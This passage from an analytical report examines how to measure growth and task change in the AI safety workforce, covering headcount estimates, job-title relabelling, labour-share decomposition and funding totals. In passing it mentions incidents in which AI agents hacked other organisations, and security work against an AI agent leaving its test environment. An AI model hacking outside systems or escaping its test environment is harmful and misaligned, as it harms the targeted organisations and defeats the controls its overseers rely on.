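The longer list also makes it hard to judge McAleese's 2022 model, which predicted 484 technical staff in 2025. He compares this with a "true value" of 604, but that is also an estimate, made from the longer list, so the model may have predicted growth fairly well from a starting figure that was too low.

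A better comparison would use one list of organisations for both years. The analyst would ask each organisation how many safety staff it had in 2022, or count the names on archived copies of its team page. The analyst would add any organisation discovered later to both years' totals, using its size in each year. If the list still missed a third of the field in both years, the totals would be too low, but the growth rate would be right.

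### Who the count leaves out

Several readers thought McAleese's numbers for the large companies were too low. One was surprised by the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another believed Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he could be underestimating the numbers at both companies because they had grown rapidly. He also acknowledged that his approach misses staff who work on safety only some of the time. For example, ten engineers who each spend a fifth of their time on safety add up to two FTEs, but a count of full-time safety teams would include none of them.

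Another reader suspected a much larger undercount, because McAleese's 2022 post had put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, while the 2025 post put it above 100. The reader suggested that McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, and that the true number in 2025 might therefore be 50 to 100 per cent higher than his count, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical staff. McAleese said he had revised the figure because he had added organisations and changed his assumption about how they grow. The new assumption would raise the figures for past years even if he had found nobody new, so the size of the revision does not show how many people he still misses. But the added organisations support the reader's point, because a list that needed additions in 2025 probably needs more.

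There is a way to estimate how many people a list misses. Ecologists count animals by catching and marking some, releasing them, and checking how many in a second catch already have marks. With two lists of names, the estimate is

people in the field ≈ (names on list A × names on list B) / names on both.

Suppose that team pages provide 600 names and the author lists of recent safety papers provide 300, with 150 names on both. Half of the authors appear on the team pages, so the team pages probably cover half of the field, which would then have 1,200 people. This method assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. In practice, people at well-known safety organisations probably publish more safety papers than others do, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Authors who wrote a single safety paper and then returned to other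 work would make the estimate too high, so the analyst must apply the same rule about who counts as a safety worker to both lists.

### Narrower and wider boundaries

No full count of the field seems to exist for 2026. The most detailed new figures cover four companies. For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column published in March, Olson (2026) asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to count safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, after the companies had declined to give figures. Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports 373 safety staff, 119 of them at Anthropic, out of more than 11,000 employees across the four companies.

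Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work, including aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure, and preventing them from harming users' mental health. The firm looked beyond job titles, so it could include people called "member of technical staff". It also included temporary safety fellows and people who take part in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find faults. Some of the 373 may therefore not be employees, so dividing by 11,000 employees to get a safety share of about 3 per cent may count people who are not part of the 11,000.

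McAleese counts 105 people at three of these companies, including non-technical staff, and does not list xAI. Replacing those 105 with Glass.ai's 373 would raise his total for the field from 1,093 to about 1,360. The companies still objected that Glass.ai's estimates were too low, but again gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks from advanced AI.

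The objection that safety is part of everyone's work is reasonable but difficult to check. If it is true, the right measure is the share of each person's time that goes to safety, and only the company could collect that. An outsider cannot distinguish an engineer who spends most of the week on safety from one who attends a monthly meeting about it.

| Count | Date | Who is included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
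| Hilton | January 2023 | People working directly to reduce the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe | About 400 FTEs |
| McAleese | 2022 | Technical and non-technical AI safety | About 400 FTEs |
| McAleese | 2025 | The same, with more organisations | About 1,100 FTEs |
| Glass.ai, for Olson | March 2026 | Safety-related staff at four companies, broadly defined | 373 people |
| Todd | Undated | People working on misalignment | Thousands |

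The January 2023 estimate comes from Hilton (2023), *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. It replaced an earlier estimate of 300, an increase of a third. Some or all of that increase may be a correction rather than growth, because Hilton describes the change as an update to his estimate.

Benjamin Todd, who has long worked with 80,000 Hours, is confident from his knowledge of the organisations in the field that the number of people is in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. He says 80,000 Hours has commissioned newer estimates, which had not appeared when he wrote. His range fits both the total of 1,360 and several times that number, so it is too wide to show whether the field grew last year.

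A more systematic count could follow the method of CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University. To estimate the size of the American AI development workforce, CSET first defined it as jobs that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. It then trained a program to recognise such jobs in postings from January 2010 to February 2026 and estimated the number of workers from a separate dataset of employee profiles.

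The same approach would be harder in AI safety because safety workers are rare. Suppose a million profiles include 1,000 safety workers. A program that finds 900 of them and wrongly flags only 0.2 per cent of everyone else would produce about 2,900 names, more than two thirds of them wrong. People would have to read all the flagged profiles, which is feasible for 2,900 but not for a million. The program would mainly be useful for finding safety workers at employers missing from every list of safety organisations.

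### Joiners, leavers and seniority

Even a perfectly accurate headcount can leave out most of what an analyst of task changes wants to know. The two organisations below both grow from 100 to 120 people in a year.

| Illustrative figures | Joined | Left | Total, start to end | Junior staff, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation A | 25 | 5 | 100 to 120 | 50 to 60 |
| Organisation B | 60 | 40 | 100 to 120 | 50 to 25 |

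Organisation A hired more people of the same kinds. Organisation B replaced much of its junior staff with senior people, as one might expect if AI had taken over coding that juniors used to do and left the work of judging results. The change could also mean that the organisation had too few managers to train beginners. If the 25 missing juniors had been promoted, nobody would have lost work. The analyst should therefore record promotions separately from hires and departures, and check time records before treating a fall in junior staff as displacement.

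The reasons people leave matter just as much. Olson gives two examples from early 2026. Zoe Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI and warned that the company was designing its models to hold users' attention at the expense of their welfare. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February and wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most. Both departures would lower a company's count of safety staff, but neither person left because AI had taken over their work.

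Whole teams can disappear in the same way. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and promised 20 per cent of its computing power for safety research. Within a year, the team no longer existed and its two leaders had left. A count of teams would show a large loss, but only a record of individual people would show how many moved to other safety work inside OpenAI or elsewhere. Such a record would also prevent a renamed team from being counted as new.

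McAleese's tables contain a similar case. They record that the technical side of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, closed in 2024 with ten FTEs, and that its advocacy work started that year with five. The net change is a loss of five FTEs. Even the separate figures for research and advocacy do not show whether any researchers became advocates or whether the rest stayed in the field.

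An analyst could track individuals rather than totals by saving each organisation's team page every six months and comparing the names. LinkedIn profiles often show whether people who left an organisation moved to another one in AI safety or left the field. The final questionnaire can then go to those who left the field.

### Headcount as a sign of automation

Headcount is the eleventh measure of AI research automation that Chan and colleagues propose. They would count the researchers at leading AI companies by team and seniority, leaving out business, marketing and legal staff and people who build products on top of existing models. These exclusions need care when applied to AI safety, because an engineer who builds a system to detect customers misusing a model could be either counted or excluded.

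The measure would also include how much researchers' performance varies, judged by their salaries, computing budgets, code contributions, or progress towards agreed goals. A widening gap could mean that AI tools have become powerful enough to give a large advantage to the people who use them well. But research performance is hard to measure, because a major discovery may follow a long period with no visible results. Code contributions are an especially poor measure now that agents write much of the code, since the number may mostly reflect how many agents someone runs.

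Chan and colleagues consider the data fairly easy to collect because personnel departments already keep records of staff and pay. A lack of data is therefore a less likely reason for the companies' refusal to give Olson their figures, though they may have no agreed definition of safety staff. Chan and colleagues rate the information as moderately to highly sensitive, mainly because disclosing salaries could cause public criticism and tension among staff, and disclosing researchers' goals could reveal a company's plans. They suggest that outside organisations start with public sources.

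A falling headcount could be a sign of automation, but a steady or rising one does not rule automation out. Chan and colleagues warn that headcount may hold up for as long as some essential step, such as setting the direction of research, still needs people. For example, if a safety evaluation takes 100 hours of coding and 20 hours of deciding what to test and judging the results, a team that runs ten evaluations a year needs 1,200 hours of human work. If AI then takes over all the coding, each evaluation needs only 20 hours. If the team has enough money for computing to run 80 evaluations a year, it now needs 1,600 hours, and its staff grows by a third. AI has displaced the 1,000 hours of coding in the original ten evaluations, but the 70 extra evaluations have added 1,400 hours of deciding and judging. This added work is a scale effect, because people were already doing the same task.

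When AI took over the coding, total human hours rose by a third, but coding fell from 1,000 hours to none and judging rose from 200 to 1,600. If AI later takes over the judging too, human hours fall to zero, however many evaluations the team runs. Headcount could therefore rise for several years and then drop suddenly, with little warning in the total. A count by role would reveal the change earlier because it would show the work moving from coding to judging.

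## Separating new work from new job titles

A measure of task creation based on job titles can be too high when employers rename jobs without changing the work, and too low when they add new tasks to a job but keep its title.

### Four kinds of relabelling

| What changes | Illustrative example | What a count of "AI safety" titles shows |
|---|---|---|
| The title, but not the duties | A content moderator becomes an "AI safety specialist" | A new job, although the work is the same |
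| The duties, but not the title | A research engineer stops writing code and starts reviewing agents | Nothing, although one task has gone and another has appeared |
| A person's assignment | A product engineer moves to a safety team | A gain if the title changes too, although the task may be old |
| An institution's name or remit | An institute drops "safety" from its name | A loss of many jobs at once, or a gain if the word is added |

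When workers get a new title but keep the same duties, counting new titles overstates task creation. Counting all titles overstates displacement as well. If ten moderators become "AI safety specialists" and do the same work, the analyst records ten jobs lost and ten gained. The net change of zero is correct, but both gross figures should also be zero. When duties change under an old title, counting titles misses both the tasks lost and the tasks gained.

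Reassignment is harder to classify because the person does start doing safety work. Hours spent on safety rise, but the added hours are not reinstatement if people already did the same task before the base date. The direction of the error also depends on the data, since a count of staff includes the person who moved, while job postings miss the move.

### What the 91 per cent counts

LinkedIn's chief executive, Daniel Shapero, presented the growth figure for AI safety at the company's Talent Connect conference in late September 2026. LinkedIn repeated it in a press release on 1 October, saying that "AI safety roles have increased 91%" in the past year. The release does not define an AI safety role alongside the figure, or give the starting number or the countries covered. It announces Hiring Assistant 2, an AI agent that LinkedIn sells to recruiters, and uses the figure to show how quickly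 employers' needs are changing. A broad definition of AI safety roles would suit that purpose better than a narrow one.

Exame and InternetUA report LinkedIn's figure as growth in vacancies, while the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reports it as growth in hiring demand. Segye Ilbo describes a field that ranges from technical research and risk reduction to policy and building safeguards into products. Besides the child-safety jobs, InternetUA's examples include a data scientist at OpenAI and a programme manager on a Meta team that handles integrity, risk and compliance. These are the journalists' examples, so they do not show which jobs LinkedIn included.

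It also matters whether LinkedIn counted vacancies or people. *LinkedIn Shares Data on Rising Job Roles* (Social Media Today, 2026) reports that the company based its list of fast-growing jobs on changes of role in members' profiles, including updated information. If LinkedIn compiled the safety figure in the same way, people who added "AI safety" to their own job titles would raise it without changing employer or duties. The article suggests that one title on the fast-growing jobs list, "new home sales specialist", may be a new name for an estate agent.

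A similar doubt applies to "AI engineer", which LinkedIn says has overtaken "machine learning engineer" as the most common AI title in job advertisements. In CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says* (2026), LinkedIn's economist Kory Kantenga says the work is essentially building models that make decisions or find patterns, then evaluating and updating them. Machine learning engineers did this long before 2022. But the article also mentions AI agents and fitting models into a company's daily work, some of which is more recent. The ranking combines the older and newer work, and Kantenga describes it as "measuring momentum for these job titles".

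The missing starting number matters too, since a rise of 91 per cent could mean 91 extra jobs or 9,100. LinkedIn reports that demand for "forward-deployed" experts, who install AI systems at customers' offices, grew by 226 per cent in a year. The Greek business paper Oikonomikos Tachydromos cites Indeed figures showing that advertisements for forward-deployed engineers rose by 5,230 per cent between January 2025 and April 2026, and warns that they started from a low level. The two figures cover different periods and categories, and both are nearly useless without the number of jobs at the start.

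### Child protection, fraud and public relations

Job postings use the word "safety" for many kinds of work. OpenAI's *Child Safety Enforcement Specialist* works on a team that detects and reviews breaches of the company's child-safety rules and enforces them. Many people would include this in AI safety because it protects children from serious harm. But social media companies employed people to do much the same work well before the end of 2022, so most of the duties would match an entry on the base list. Whether a job belongs to AI safety is a separate question from whether its tasks are new, and readers can't determine either from the title.

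OpenAI also advertised for a data scientist in safety, listing fraud, security analytics, alignment research and biosecurity among the helpful backgrounds. Two people hired under this title could do almost unrelated work, one looking for stolen payment cards and the other measuring whether a model deceives its users. OpenAI promises "novel problems where there are no existing playbooks", but its belief that these problems are new is not evidence that nobody worked on them before.

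In 2026 several AI companies also advertised jobs that involve communicating about safety. Marketing Brew found that OpenAI wanted a "strategic narrative and impact lead" for its Intelligence and Investigations team, which also employs the child-safety specialists. The duties included preparing reviews of what the company's safety work had achieved, for publications, threat reports and workshops, and explaining the uncertainties that remained. OpenAI has since taken the listing down.

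Anthropic advertised for a head of "GTM narrative" ("go to market", or sales strategy), whose duties included telling business customers about the "transformative potential of safe AI". Cohere, a Canadian AI company, wanted a senior manager to prepare its messages on security, open-source models and copyright.

Sorting tasks by the purpose of their output separates these jobs. Anthropic's posting describes sales work, so the job belongs outside AI safety even though the text contains the word "safe". Only part of Cohere's job concerns safety. OpenAI's is borderline, but a count that includes policy work could reasonably include it, because outsiders need accurate accounts of a company's safeguards to judge them. Even then, the task is at most expanded, not new, because OpenAI published an account of the risks and safeguards of its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022.

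### Reassigned engineers and renamed institutes

In August 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. In March, Glass.ai had counted 119 safety staff at the company. Adding all 150 engineers would raise that count to 269, an increase of 126 per cent with no new hires.

Few engineers in reliability, privacy and security would belong in a narrow count of AI safety. Reliability work keeps a service running, and privacy work protects customers' data. Some security work protects against serious harm, such as the theft of a model or an AI agent leaving its test environment. An analyst would need to know each engineer's duties to decide whom to count. Most of those duties, such as restricting access to servers, are decades old.

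The move could still be connected to automation. If AI agents now write the product code that these engineers used to write, AI has displaced their coding work and the company has given them other work. If Anthropic postponed the product work instead, AI displaced none of it. The records of the product teams they left could show which happened, but the security teams' records would look the same in both cases.

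Governments have relabelled whole institutions. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, announced a new team on criminal misuse, and said the Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the start. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security and assessing foreign AI systems.

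An analyst who counted only organisations with "AI safety" in their names would drop both institutes in 2025, when they were renamed. The British institute has 50 of the 604 technical staff in McAleese's count, so its renaming alone would make technical AI safety appear to shrink by 8 per cent. Counting the institutes throughout, whatever their names, avoids that error but could hide a real change of remit. Comparing the duties in job postings from 2024 and 2026 would show how much of the work changed.

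### When the title stays and the work changes

*The Evolution of Work in the United States* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2020) measures this case over a much longer period, using the text of job advertisements in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe* from 1950 to 2000. It sorts duties into types, such as routine cognitive work (bookkeeping, for example), analytic work and dealing with people. The sorting relies on counts of words associated with each type, and on a language-processing method that finds words employers used in similar ways.

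American work shifted from routine tasks towards analytic and interactive ones more than earlier research had found, and a substantial part of the shift took place within narrowly defined job titles. Many earlier studies had given each occupation a fixed or rarely updated description, so they could detect the shift mainly when people moved between occupations. Studies of AI safety that rely on titles have the same limitation. Suppose a team has ten "research engineers" from 2022 to 2026, and the share of their time spent writing code falls from 60 to 20 per cent. A count of titles would show no change, although the equivalent of four full-time jobs has moved from coding to other tasks.

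The newspaper study has limits as a guide to AI safety. Its three newspapers are published in New York and Boston, and their advertisements, like online postings, show only what employers asked for. The study also covers fifty years, which gave duties more time to change under the same title than the few years AI safety has had since 2022. But AI agents have changed coding much faster than most twentieth-century technology changed office work. Wang and colleagues' figures for changes within similar jobs support the newspaper study's finding over a shorter period.

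### Counting jobs by duties at both dates

A count based on duties avoids misleading titles if it uses the same rules at the start and end of the period. The invented figures below start from a title count that grows as much as LinkedIn's.

| Jobs (illustrative) | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI safety" in the title | 100 | 191 | +91% |
| – with safety duties | 80 | 120 | +50% |
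| – without safety duties | 20 | 71 | +255% |
| Safety duties under another title | 60 | 55 | −8% |
| All jobs with safety duties | 140 | 175 | +25% |

Of the 91 extra titles, 51 belong to jobs without safety duties. The other 40 involve safety, but the number of safety jobs under other titles fell by five, perhaps because some employers gave existing jobs the fashionable title. The net increase in safety jobs is therefore 35, or 25 per cent.

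An analyst can make the same correction to a published growth figure without reading every job. Two shares are needed for each year: *p*, the share of titled jobs that involve safety duties, and *c*, the share of all safety jobs that have the title. With 1 and 2 standing for the two years,

true growth factor = title growth factor × (*p*₂ / *p*₁) × (*c*₁ / *c*₂).

Here *p* falls from 0.800 to 0.628 and *c* rises from 0.571 to 0.686, so the corrected growth factor is 1.25 rather than 1.91. If employers had used the label the same way in both years, keeping both shares constant, the title count would have given the right growth rate even though it miscounted the jobs in both years.

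Estimating *p* is fairly easy, because the analyst can read a sample of titled jobs. To estimate *c*, the analyst must also find safety jobs that aren't labeled as such, either by reading other postings at AI companies, universities and government bodies, or by using a classifier and correcting for its errors. Outside analysts cannot currently correct LinkedIn's own figure, because they cannot sample its "AI safety roles" without knowing which jobs those are.

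Rathinam and Kinoshita give a related reason for counting by duties in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026), the CSET study of American AI developers. They argue that counts based on occupations or skills can be too high because they mix people who build AI systems with people who use AI tools in other jobs and people whose tasks AI may change. A count of safety titles can similarly mix people who test or restrain AI systems with people who write about safety or apply a company's safety rules in an ordinary office job.

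Coders should classify postings by their duties alone, so someone else should first remove titles, employers' names and dates and shuffle the two years together. Otherwise, a coder who expects the field to have grown may be more likely to count recent jobs as safety work. The analyst should also decide in advance what counts as safety work, because including child protection in only the second year would make the field appear to grow even if the work hadn't changed.

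### Linking titles and following people

Classifying duties gives the right totals, but it does not show which new titles replaced which old ones. To find out, the analyst can compare the duties listed under each new title with those in older postings, starting with postings from the same employer. Suppose a company advertised for a "trust and safety analyst" with five duties in 2024. In 2026 it advertised for an "AI safety analyst" with the same five duties and a sixth, testing how a chatbot answers children. The postings share five of six distinct duties, an overlap of 83 per cent. The analyst should treat the second job as a continuation of the first and pass the sixth duty to the coders as a possible new task.

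The cut-off for a match needs testing on jobs known to be the same. OpenAI's role on recursive self-improvement, which had three titles in 2026, would make a good test case. If the cut-off treats those as three different jobs, it is too strict. An employer may also split one job into two, so the program should allow an old title to match several new ones. Similar text can also mislead, because a manager may copy last year's posting for a job that has changed, so people should read at least a sample of the matches.

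Individual career histories show how people came to hold a new title, which job postings do not. If a profile changes from "software engineer" to "security engineer" at the same company in August 2026, the person may be one of Anthropic's reassigned engineers. If forty people in one department change their titles in the same month, the department has probably changed its name. A new employee who came from a university fits neither case. Profiles give only titles and dates, so the analyst should ask a sample of these people how they spent a typical week before and after the change.

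### When employers gain from the label

Calling a job AI safety work may help an employer attract applicants who want to reduce the risks of AI, and it may reassure customers and regulators. Marketing Brew links the new communications jobs to public fears and to incidents in which AI agents hacked other organisations. A company under that pressure could describe ordinary product testing as safety work without saying anything false.

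Counting duties instead of titles does not remove this problem, because employers also write the duties. "Evaluate model behaviour before release" could describe a search for dangerous abilities or a check that a chatbot is polite. Other evidence includes time records, the reports and code that the person produced, and what work would stop if the post stayed empty for six months. Employers have less reason to embellish this evidence, but outsiders seldom have any of it.

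Organisations can also have an incentive to avoid the word "safety". The US AI Safety Institute dropped it from its name after a change of government, and organisations that depend on public money may prefer "security" or "standards" for work they would have called safety in 2023. The share of safety jobs with "safety" in the title could then fall, and a count of titles would understate growth in safety work.

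When some jobs have ambiguous duties, the analyst should calculate growth both with and without them. Suppose that 10 of the 140 safety jobs in the first year are ambiguous, and 30 of the 175 in the second. Growth is 25 per cent with the ambiguous jobs and about 12 per cent without them, since the total then rises from 130 to 145. The gap between the two figures is a fair measure of how much the result depends on accepting employers' labels, and it will be widest in years when employers benefit most from calling jobs safety work.

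## Separating changes in tasks from growth in funding

Classifying jobs by their duties keeps new titles from being counted as new work, but the number of safety jobs can still grow because funders have more money. Economists face the same problem when they study whole economies, where total pay rises with output whether or not people's tasks change. Acemoglu and Restrepo have a method for separating the effects of output growth and task changes. AI safety lacks most of the data their method needs, but the method's steps show what a substitute would have to provide.

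### Splitting the growth in pay

The method starts from the wage bill, which is everything employers pay for labour. In one industry it equals value added (sales minus purchases from suppliers) times the labour share. For the whole economy,

wage bill = GDP × sum over industries of (industry's share of GDP × industry's labour share).

The productivity effect is growth in output. If GDP rises by 10 per cent and nothing else changes, so does pay. The composition effect appears when activity moves between industries that spend different proportions of their value added on people. The substitution effect and the change in task content both alter the labour share inside an industry, and telling them apart takes a formula:

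labour share = 1 / (1 + ((1 − Γ) / Γ) × (*r* / *w*)^(1 − σ)).

Γ is the task content, the share of tasks that people do. The prices of labour and capital, *w* and *r*, are adjusted for how productive each is. σ measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is 1, prices don't affect the labour share, which equals Γ. In the model's simplest case, Γ is *N* − *I*.

Acemoglu and Restrepo take σ to be 0.8, from an earlier estimate. Suppose *w* rises by 12 per cent relative to *r*. In an industry with a labour share of 60 per cent, the formula then gives a new share of 60.5 per cent, a substitution effect of half a point. If the share has actually fallen to 54 per cent, they attribute the 6.5-point gap to a change in task content. Their estimate of that change is therefore a residual, the part of the change in labour share that prices do not explain.

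The table shows the full calculation for an invented economy. GDP grows from 100 to 110. Factories' share of GDP falls from 50 to 40 per cent, and their labour share falls from 60 to 54 per cent. Services' share of GDP rises from 50 to 60 per cent, and their labour share rises from 70 to 72 per cent. Prices alone would have raised the labour share in both sectors by half a percentage point.

| Step (illustrative) | Wage bill |
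|---|---|
| Start | 65.0 |
| Productivity effect | +6.5 |
| Composition effect | +1.1 |
| Substitution effect | +0.6 |
| Task content in factories | −2.9 |
| Task content in services | +1.0 |
| End | 71.3 |

Acemoglu and Restrepo treat a fall in an industry's task content as displacement and a rise as reinstatement. They average the changes over five years to reduce the effect of errors in the labour shares, then sum the falls and the rises separately across industries. In the example, displacement is 2.9 and reinstatement is 1.0.

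### American industries since 1947

Applied to the private sector in the United States, the method gives two very different periods.

| Change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage bill per head of population | +2.5% | +1.33% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |

In the first period, displacement and reinstatement almost cancelled out, and pay grew with productivity. In the second, displacement was faster and reinstatement slower, which together reduced labour demand by about 10 per cent over thirty years. Composition and substitution had little effect in either period.

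Acemoglu and Restrepo measured changes in task content as a residual, which can include unrelated effects, so they checked it against direct evidence for 1987–2017. Task content moved against labour in industries that used more robots or had more routine jobs, and towards labour in industries where more people worked in occupations with many new titles on Lin's list. These correlations support their reading, but moving work abroad also shifted measured task content against labour, because the industry then buys the work instead of paying its own staff. Similarly, if an AI safety organisation hired outside contractors to review transcripts, its labour share would fall although people still did the reviewing.

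### Why one field shows only the net change

Separating displacement from reinstatement depends on the strong assumption that an industry does not automate and create new tasks at the same time. If an industry does both within five years, the estimates capture only the net change, which is why Acemoglu and Restrepo describe them as lower bounds. They can estimate both effects only because they have data on dozens of industries, some with rising labor task content and some with falling. If they had treated the American economy of 1947–1987 as a single industry, they would have found displacement of 0.01 per cent a year and no reinstatement.

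AI safety as a whole would be such a single industry. Dividing it into organisations would help in principle, but small organisations have erratic accounts, and the method counts errors in them as gross change. Suppose ten equal organisations all have a stable labour share, but each year five report it three points too high and five report it three points too low. The method would find 1.5 points of displacement and 1.5 points of reinstatement, although no organisation's labour share had changed. Averaging over five years would reduce the error, but a five-year window that starts at the end of 2022 doesn't end until the end of 2027.

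### The inputs that AI safety lacks

The largest gap is the lack of a market value for the output. A car maker's value added is calculated from what customers pay. Organisations that live on grants usually give their reports and tools away, and a safety team inside an AI company has no sales of its own. National accountants value the output of non-profits at what it cost to produce, but by that method a grant that doubled spending would double measured output, even if the organisation produced nothing more.

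Valuing output at cost also hides automation, because value added excludes purchases from suppliers, including rented cloud computing. If a safety organisation replaced half its staff with AI agents running on rented machines, its labour share of value added would stay close to 100 per cent. The labour share is therefore better measured against the organisation's whole budget.

Price changes also make it harder to measure changes in tasks. For the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed that labour's productivity grew 2 per cent a year faster than capital's before 1987, and 1.46 per cent faster afterwards. In safety research the capital is mostly AI, whose productivity has probably grown much faster than people's. Suppose that the effective price of AI's work fell to a tenth while wages stayed the same. If σ is 0.8, prices alone would raise the labour share from 60 to about 70 per cent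 under the formula, so an unchanged share would mean that net displacement had lowered it by about ten points. If σ is 1.2, prices alone would lower the share to about 49 per cent, so an unchanged share would mean net reinstatement. Nobody has estimated σ for safety research, so even the direction of the change in task content would be a guess.

The method also assumes competitive markets. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that their estimates could be wrong if employers' power over wages changes. In AI safety, where one funder pays for much of the work and a few AI companies compete for the same people, that power has very probably changed.

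### Computing as a share of spending

The nearest substitute for the labour share is the thirteenth measure that Chan and colleagues propose, the capital share of spending on AI research and development:

capital share = 100 × computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending.

The total includes pay, computing and other costs such as rent, so the labour share is somewhat less than 100% minus the capital share. Chan and colleagues rate the measure as highly feasible because companies already track these costs for budgets and taxes. They suggest governments could collect the figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

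The capital share is expected to rise as AI takes over work that people did, but it can also rise because a company runs larger training runs, pays more for computing or wastes it. Suppose a safety team spends $2 million on staff and $0.5 million on computing, so its capital share is 20 per cent. It then receives $1.5 million for experiments on larger models and spends it all on computing. Its capital share rises to 50 per cent, although its staff still do all the work they did before. Falling prices cause the opposite error. If the team had instead bought its original amount of computing at half the price, its capital share would have fallen to 11 per cent with no less automation than before.

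Chan and colleagues suggest combining the capital share with a record of what the computing is for. Agents that work for the staff run on models that are already trained, so this would separate automation from bigger training runs. It would not be enough in safety research, because testing a model also means running it. An agent that writes an evaluation and the model that takes it would both count as the same kind of computing. A safety team would have to record the computing used by agents doing its work separately from the computing used by the models it studies.

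Donated computing does not appear in budgets. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia committed five years of computing, which it valued at $250 million, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. If a recipient recorded only the money it spends, its labour share would look higher than it is.

### Budget, labour share and cost per person

Even with these faults, the labour share links money to people through an identity that is true by definition:

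headcount = budget × labour share / cost per person.

Suppose an organisation's budget doubles, the cost of employing one person rises by 25 per cent, and the labour share falls from 80 to 60 per cent.

| Illustrative | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $20 million | $40 million |
| Labour share | 80% | 60% |
| Spending on people | $16 million | $24 million |
| Cost per person | $200,000 | $250,000 |
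| Headcount | 80 | 96 |

Headcount rises by 20 per cent, because 2 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 1.2. If the labour share had not changed, the new budget would have paid for 128 people at the new salaries. If the budget had not changed, it would have paid for 48 people at the new labour share and salaries.

The difference between 128 and 96 does not by itself measure displacement. AI may have taken over the work of 32 people, or the work of 50 while new tasks created work for 18. The organisation may also have started experiments that need more computing, without displacing anyone. The identity removes the effects of the budget and salaries, but the analyst needs time records to explain why the labour share changed.

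Real organisations are changing in the same directions as this example. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its work in these areas describes encouraging grantees to spend more, including on computing and on higher salaries to compete for staff. A single funder's advice can therefore raise budgets and the cost per person while lowering the labour share.

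For American non-profits, the analyst can use public tax returns. Form 990 lists total expenses, spending on salaries and the number of employees, which is enough to calculate a labour share and an average cost per employee. The employee count includes everyone who worked there during the year, so it overstates the size of an organisation with many short-term staff. The returns often appear many months after the year they cover, and they do not show which tasks people did.

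### How much money there is

Coefficient Giving's own figures form the most consistent funding series. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion that year, including $352 million it had already committed in August.

Commitments can be spent over several years, though. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research group, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Together that is about $138 million in commitments but about $58 million a year in spending. Organisations also need time to hire and plan, as Coefficient Giving notes, so staff paid from a grant made in August 2026 may not appear in any headcount until 2027. Comparing people and money in the same year will therefore make the labour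 share look too low when funding is growing fast.

The best recent list for the wider field is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online platform for public grantmaking. Its 1 November edition covers thirteen funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
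| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Nine others | about $62 million | about $338 million |
| Total | about $566 million | about $1.85 billion |

The total for 2026 is more than three times that for 2025, but part of the increase is uncertain. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials it has since removed. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate based on grants it was finalising in June, and by November it had not published a list of them. Two of the nine smaller funders have no figure for 2025. Some money is also counted twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants.

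Funding totals for past years also get revised. The 2025 entry for Coefficient Giving adds up two of its funds from public records, and the total for one of them fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient Giving had re-dated or reclassified grants. Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million counts different work and may leave out its AI policy grants. A growth rate calculated with 2025 from one source and 2026 from the other would therefore mix changes in funding with differences in what the sources count.

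Manifund also runs Trace, a database of individual grants. *Announcing Trace*, from August 2026, reported a total of $2.8 billion in grants since 2003, and by November the total was $3.5 billion. Some of that increase may be older grants, which the database adds as it finds them. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some fund totals are guesses. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace estimates $25 million in 2026, while the bulletin expects $40 million.

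Relabelling can also change the funding totals for each cause area. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) used websites to classify 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended for grants. If a group that worked on several risks rewrites its website around AI, its grants move into the AI total even if its work has changed little.

The bulletin's largest omission is what AI companies spend on their own safety staff, because it covers funders. Companies that declined to give Olson even a headcount are unlikely to publish a safety budget. If grants tripled from $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion while company spending rose from a hypothetical $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion, total funding would grow by 88 per cent, compared with 200 per cent for grants alone. The bulletin also mostly leaves out government institutes. Dividing its 2025 total by McAleese's count of about 1,100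 people gives about $515,000 a head, but this figure means little because many of those people work for companies or governments, and part of the money pays for later years.

### Comparing tasks inside one organisation

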